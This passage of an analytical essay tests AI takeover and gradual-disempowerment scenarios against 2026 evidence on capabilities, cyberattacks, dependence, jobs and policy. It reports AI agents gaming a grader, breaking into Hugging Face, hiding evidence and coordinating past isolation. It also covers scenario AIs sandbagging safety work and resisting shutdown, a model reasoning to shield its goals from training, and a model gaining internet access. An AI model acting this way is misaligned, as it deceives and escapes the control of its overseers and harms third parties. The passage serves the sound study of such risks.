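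In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using an AI it doesn't trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause would hardly affect that decision, because if things go badly there may be no courts left to hear a lawsuit. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that such a law might still prevent smaller harms, and that someone who worries mainly about criminals using AI could reasonably test it against another story.

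The team also used the method on its own recommendations while writing *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as "the least bad plan we currently know of". The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realized that neither country could be confident the other was complying, because much of the technology for checking didn't exist yet. So they added a crash program to develop it, an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. This also changed their real-world priorities, because a government that starts funding this research only when it wants a treaty will be too late.

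*AI 2040* recommends a plan rather than forecasting events, so it wouldn't be proved wrong if the two governments never signed anything. Its claims about cause and effect could still be wrong. For instance, the plan would lose one of its main supports if governments funded the research generously and inspectors still couldn't find a hidden data center.

A sympathetic writer can write a scenario in which almost any policy succeeds. Turner and Kokotajlo say that a good story is only a minimum requirement, and warn that writing one in detail can make it seem more likely than it is. One commenter doubted that real leaders follow their incentives closely enough for the method to work. The commenter thought a public insult from Xi Jinping would change American AI policy a great deal without changing American interests.

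In 2023 the British Government Office for Science described five possible worlds in 2030, which differ in things like how capable AI is, how safe it is, and who controls it. In one, AI causes widespread disruption to jobs. In another, it disappoints. Officials can ask whether a policy would work in all five, so they don't plan only for a single future that never comes. But the office did not present any of the five as a forecast, so events in 2030 can't prove it wrong. *AI 2027* is more useful for finding out whether its writers understand where AI is going, while the British scenarios are better for finding policies that don't depend on that understanding.

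### The ending doesn't follow from the beginning

*AI 2027* could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about the takeover. A very capable AI would get the same test scores and earn the same revenue whether it was loyal or waiting for a chance to take over.

Suppose that in early 2025 someone thought there was a 40 percent chance of AI progress roughly as fast as in the scenario. They put the chance of an AI takeover at 25 percent if progress was that fast and 2 percent if it wasn't, which made their overall estimate about 11 percent. If progress then turns out to be fast, they should raise their estimate to 25 percent, and this large change is why the grading matters. But further correct predictions about speed can't raise the estimate further, because the 25 percent depends on the AI's goals and how people respond.

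The scenario does make predictions about those things, but most come late. In 2027, OpenBrain's AI starts reasoning in a form that people can't read, does part of its safety research badly on purpose, and survives a vote on whether to shut it down. The earlier predictions about motives are less informative. In the scenario's 2025, AI flatters its users and sometimes lies in staged tests, but someone who thought these were minor faults that developers would fix could have predicted the same. The last predictions are about the killing in 2030, when people can no longer act on them.

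The predictions about people and governments matter more to the ending than those about technology, and their results have been more mixed. No company has a lead as large as OpenBrain's, and China hasn't merged its AI projects. A closer race looks more like Veld's version of the story, in which several AIs bargain with one another, than like the original. It isn't safer, because a company whose rivals are a few weeks behind has even less time to investigate a warning. But the mixed results are a reason to have less confidence in this particular route than the grades for revenue and coding might suggest.

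### Putting dates on a slow story

There is no similar report card for the gradual scenarios because they make almost no predictions that can be checked. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be much the same whether the process took twenty years or sixty. Kasirzadeh sets her "perfect storm" scenario in 2040, but as an illustration rather than a forecast. Writers can extrapolate sudden scenarios from AI's ability at coding and research, which several organizations measure every few months. Gradual scenarios depend on how companies, voters and ministries behave, and far fewer people collect data on this.

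It is also unclear what event the date refers to. In November, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that the commentator janus asked what people meant by this, and whether we might already have lost control three months ago. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered that some people mean extinction and others mean something closer to gradual disempowerment. With definitions this different, two people could disagree in a year about whether the prediction had come true.

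A dated version would have to predict things that people could observe. With invented numbers, a forecast for one rich country might look like this:

1. By 2030, AI makes a third of large companies' hiring and pricing decisions without a person's approval.
2. By 2033, workers' share of national income has fallen from 60 percent to 50.
3. By 2035, tax revenue has grown faster than the economy, but government payments have replaced less than half of what the typical household lost in wages.
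4. By 2038, a government has promised voters that it would take a major public service back from AI, tried to do so, and given up.

The first two predictions would test only whether automation was spreading, because they could also come true in a country where people were doing very well, with short working weeks and generous dividends. The third and fourth would test whether institutions stop serving people they no longer need, which is the part of the argument that Davidson and other critics dispute.

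The forecast would also need to include outcomes that would count against it. If payments to households rose as fast as wages fell, and kept rising through several elections in which AI companies campaigned to cut them, that would be strong evidence that people can keep power without being needed. Comparing countries could also test the forecast, because the argument implies that governments should become less responsive first in the countries that automate most.

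## What do recent tests, incidents and social trends show about the steps in these stories?

People can already check several of the steps in these stories, though no experiment can show how the stories end. These steps include what AI can do, why it misbehaves, how much people depend on it and how they respond to warnings.

### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of AI's progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, which is explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can do,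 not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than a person would.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold a year and would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, by November 2027.

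A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do three days of a professional's job. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and mostly have answers a computer can check. The people it times are also new to the project, so they work more slowly than somebody who knows it well. AI does worse when the work is messier. For example, Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

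Companies' own records show shorter horizons. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. Naam used data like these to estimate the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools at OpenAI.

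| Tasks | Success rate | Length in human time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test tasks, best public models | 50% | Up to 27 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 35% | 4 to 8 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks, Naam's adjusted estimate | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Google's internal tasks | 80% | 9 minutes |

The higher success rate explains only part of the gap. Naam estimates that projections from test scores at the same 80 percent success rate are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

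A takeover would be a long and messy project, so the real tasks are probably the better guide. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each as long as the AI's 50 percent horizon. If the steps are independent, the whole plan works about once in 1,000 attempts. If the AI can try each step up to five times without anyone noticing, the chance rises to 73 percent. But in practice, repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third. If each step had a one-in-three chance of being impossible for the AI, the plan would have less than a 2 percent chance of working, however many times the AI retried.

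That protection lasts only while the steps are near the limit of what AI can do, and that limit is rising. The sudden takeover stories would look much weaker if the length of tasks AI can complete in METR's tests kept doubling for a year or two while its success rate on companies' real tasks leveled off. At present both are rising, but success on real tasks is rising more slowly.

### A simulated company network

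Sable and several of the other fictional AIs have to break into computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network to test whether real AIs could do the same. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation, without human help. The simulation's designers had not planted a way in. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours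 and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the conditions favored the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it or responding to the attack. It was smaller and simpler than most real networks, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But AISI thinks the models could do even better with a bigger budget or better tools.

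Steady progress can look like a sudden leap, with models going from no successes to nothing but successes within months. If an attack takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. When every current model fails a test, testers therefore learn little about how close the next model is to passing it. This is a problem for any plan that relies on tests to detect a dangerous ability in good time.

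This is the best recent evidence for the abilities that the sudden stories assume, though it covers only one of them and hardly bears on gradual disempowerment. AISI plans a new version with stricter isolation and two starting positions, one of them outside the network. The early part of Sable's story would be harder to believe if models still got in but ordinary security teams regularly caught and removed them.

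### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The main evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's development is METR's November estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it could easily be too high. Even if it is right, work overall could be going only about twice as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

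Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that OpenAI used a similar measure and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this while the strongest evidence is redacted. METR takes no money from AI companies but needs their permission to investigate. It disclosed that Anthropic had offered one of the report's writers a job during the project, which the writer declined.

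At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI was worth $2,400 in October, 62 percent more than in September. If use kept growing at that rate for a year and models still improved at the same pace, an intelligence explosion would be much less likely. If progress doubled again at several companies and they published the data, the evidence for an intelligence explosion would be hard to dismiss.

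### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence about motives. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated it for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its experiments, according to Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Greenblatt works. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 attacked Hugging Face.

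The agents seem to have been trying to pass a test. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* explains that OpenAI had accidentally given them some impossible tasks. They found a way to get a passing score anyway, but then wrongly came to believe that the grading system would fail them for cheating. They tried to learn more about how the system worked, and the attack became part of that effort. They covered up evidence of what they had done. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result.

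This incident resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the agents broke into another company's computers to pursue a goal that had nothing to do with that company. But their goal was narrow, just a score, so the incident is closer to Christiano's story about measurable targets than to the story of Sable, which has long-term plans of its own. The coordination is more surprising, because most stories with many AIs have to explain why the AIs would work together, and these agents did so within days. Their coordination also makes it easier to imagine many systems failing people at the same time, as in Christiano's sudden collapse.

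Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Cotra wrote that this incident, compared with those of six months earlier, felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. Her estimate seems reasonable for the agents' willingness to break rules and ability to organize, but too high for everything else a takeover requires. The agents were still running on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and a takeover would require keeping power against people determined to take it back.

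The investigation also left a lot out. OpenAI set its terms and limited it to one week of an incident that lasted about two months. The investigators had six days in the company's offices, and on the last day they learned some of the most important facts about how the agents organized themselves. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was.

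It was not the only case. In May, METR had used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list doesn't show how often agents do this, because it leaves out the tasks on which they behaved well.

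Developers can now remove impossible tasks and flawed grading and see whether this sort of behavior stops. If it stopped and didn't return through several generations of more capable models, it would look like an ordinary bug, and both Christiano's story and the sudden ones would lose support. If it stopped for a year and then returned in a form that was harder to spot, it would fit the pattern Christiano worries about.

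### Does AI try to protect its goals?

In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape future models. This may be an early form of the reasoning behind a treacherous turn.

GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so its behavior isn't evidence of a hidden plan against them. Apollo worries that an AI with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those goals. An AI that believes its goals are good might also misunderstand what its developers want and resist their attempts to correct it.

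The finding makes one step of the sudden stories more plausible, but it doesn't show how often such reasoning changes a model's behavior or whether it would change what the model learns. Researchers could test this by giving models a harmless but unusual goal and then trying to train it away. If training removed the goal from more capable models as readily as from weaker ones, even when the models could identify the training's purpose, the treacherous turn would be less worrying, but the gradual stories would be mostly unaffected.

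### How much do people already depend on AI?

*Who's in Charge?*, the early-2026 study by Anthropic researchers and colleagues, looked for signs of lost independence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. An AI classified the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read people's private messages. It looked for three kinds of risk, each with a severe form:

- Distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirms somebody's theory that people are persecuting them. This occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.
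- Distorted value judgments, such as when Claude tells a user whether a partner is a bad person. The rate was about 1 in 2,100.
- Distorted actions, such as when a user sends a message that Claude wrote about a deeply personal matter. The rate was about 1 in 6,000.

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 of the first kind. Milder forms were much more common, and the risk seemed to increase between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated the riskier conversations more highly. A company that trained its AI to maximize those ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse, which is how Christiano's story about proxies begins.

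The study measured potential for harm and usually couldn't show what people did after the conversation ended. It covered only consumer users of one company's product. Letting Claude write an apology may be a poor decision, but it doesn't reduce a person's control over the government. Knowing whether institutions can still work without AI would be more useful for judging the stories of gradual loss of control.

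AI companies already seem to depend on AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Investigators depend on AI too. METR's team had so much material on the Hugging Face attack that reading it by hand was "completely infeasible", so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Wijk found its analysis very credulous about the agents' own explanations. The team did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

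That is real dependence, and it supports both kinds of story. It makes it harder for people to take a task back later, and it would give an AI that was hiding something a useful job. If a company switched its AI off for a month and the work slowed but carried on, that would be good evidence against such dependence.

### Jobs and wages

The first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that employers stop needing people. The evidence on this is mixed and mostly concerns workers at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but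 it found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Companies may find it easier not to hire a beginner than to dismiss an experienced worker. In that case the effect would appear first among young people and reach others later. But a weak economy also hurts beginners most, and the Canadian result suggests that something besides AI is involved.

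Workers' share of the economy has fallen, though AI is probably not the main reason. In the United States, workers received about 54 percent of business output in late 2025, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began keeping records in 1947. (Their share of national income, a broader measure, is higher.) The share of business output has been drifting down since about 2000, long before companies had AI that could do office work. If Kulveit and colleagues' model is right, rising wages would not be very reassuring.

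None of these figures tests the more disputed claim that institutions serve people less once they no longer need people. The Gradual Disempowerment Index, which Duvenaud mentioned to Wiblin, is meant to track how much agency people are losing, but that loss is hard to measure. Suppose AI makes 30 percent of a city's decisions this year, up from 10 percent last year, but the council tried to overrule it 50 times and succeeded each time. An index based on delegation would show a large loss of agency, while one based on whether people can still reverse decisions would show none.

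The job data are compatible with both gradual disempowerment and an ordinary change in the kinds of work people do. A better test would be whether governments in the most automated places end up spending less on their citizens' health and education.

### Did the warnings lead to a correction?

The Hugging Face attack was arguably the medium-sized failure that Christiano feared might never come, and people did react to it.

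On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

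A model had got out of bounds again just two months after the attack, so the first round of corrections had not been enough. But OpenAI seems to have been more cautious this time, since it stopped its most important work over a much smaller failure. The second pause lasted only eleven days, about a tenth of the time METR's horizons take to double.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all the leading companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Trump still signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by companies, on September 29. On December 3, the White House said six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Members of Congress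 have proposed bills that go further, but reporting an incident like July's was still voluntary when the METR investigation came out.

The public would probably accept stricter rules. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought too slowly. This partly supports Jedlička's view that society will resist. But people can hold this opinion without acting on it, and the survey that Kokotajlo's team follows found no rise in the number of people who consider AI an important issue.

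Meanwhile, the race has continued, with Anthropic releasing a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9 and OpenAI following with GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17. In early December, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that Anthropic had taken some steps on its own and that OpenAI had agreed to admit outside evaluators in some form. These changes make the companies easier to inspect but do not yet slow them down.

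This record counts against stories in which hardly anyone reacts, such as the Production Web. It better fits *AI 2027*, in which people notice the danger but keep going. It also fits Christiano's account of a society that fixes each failure and then relies on the systems more. However, the record covers less than six months, and governments often take years to pass a law after a disaster.

A pause that put a company at a disadvantage would be much stronger evidence of correction. For example, a company might hold back a finished model for several months because an auditor was not satisfied, while its competitors released theirs. The White House has promised minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by January 31, 2027, but their force will be untested until an auditor objects to a release.
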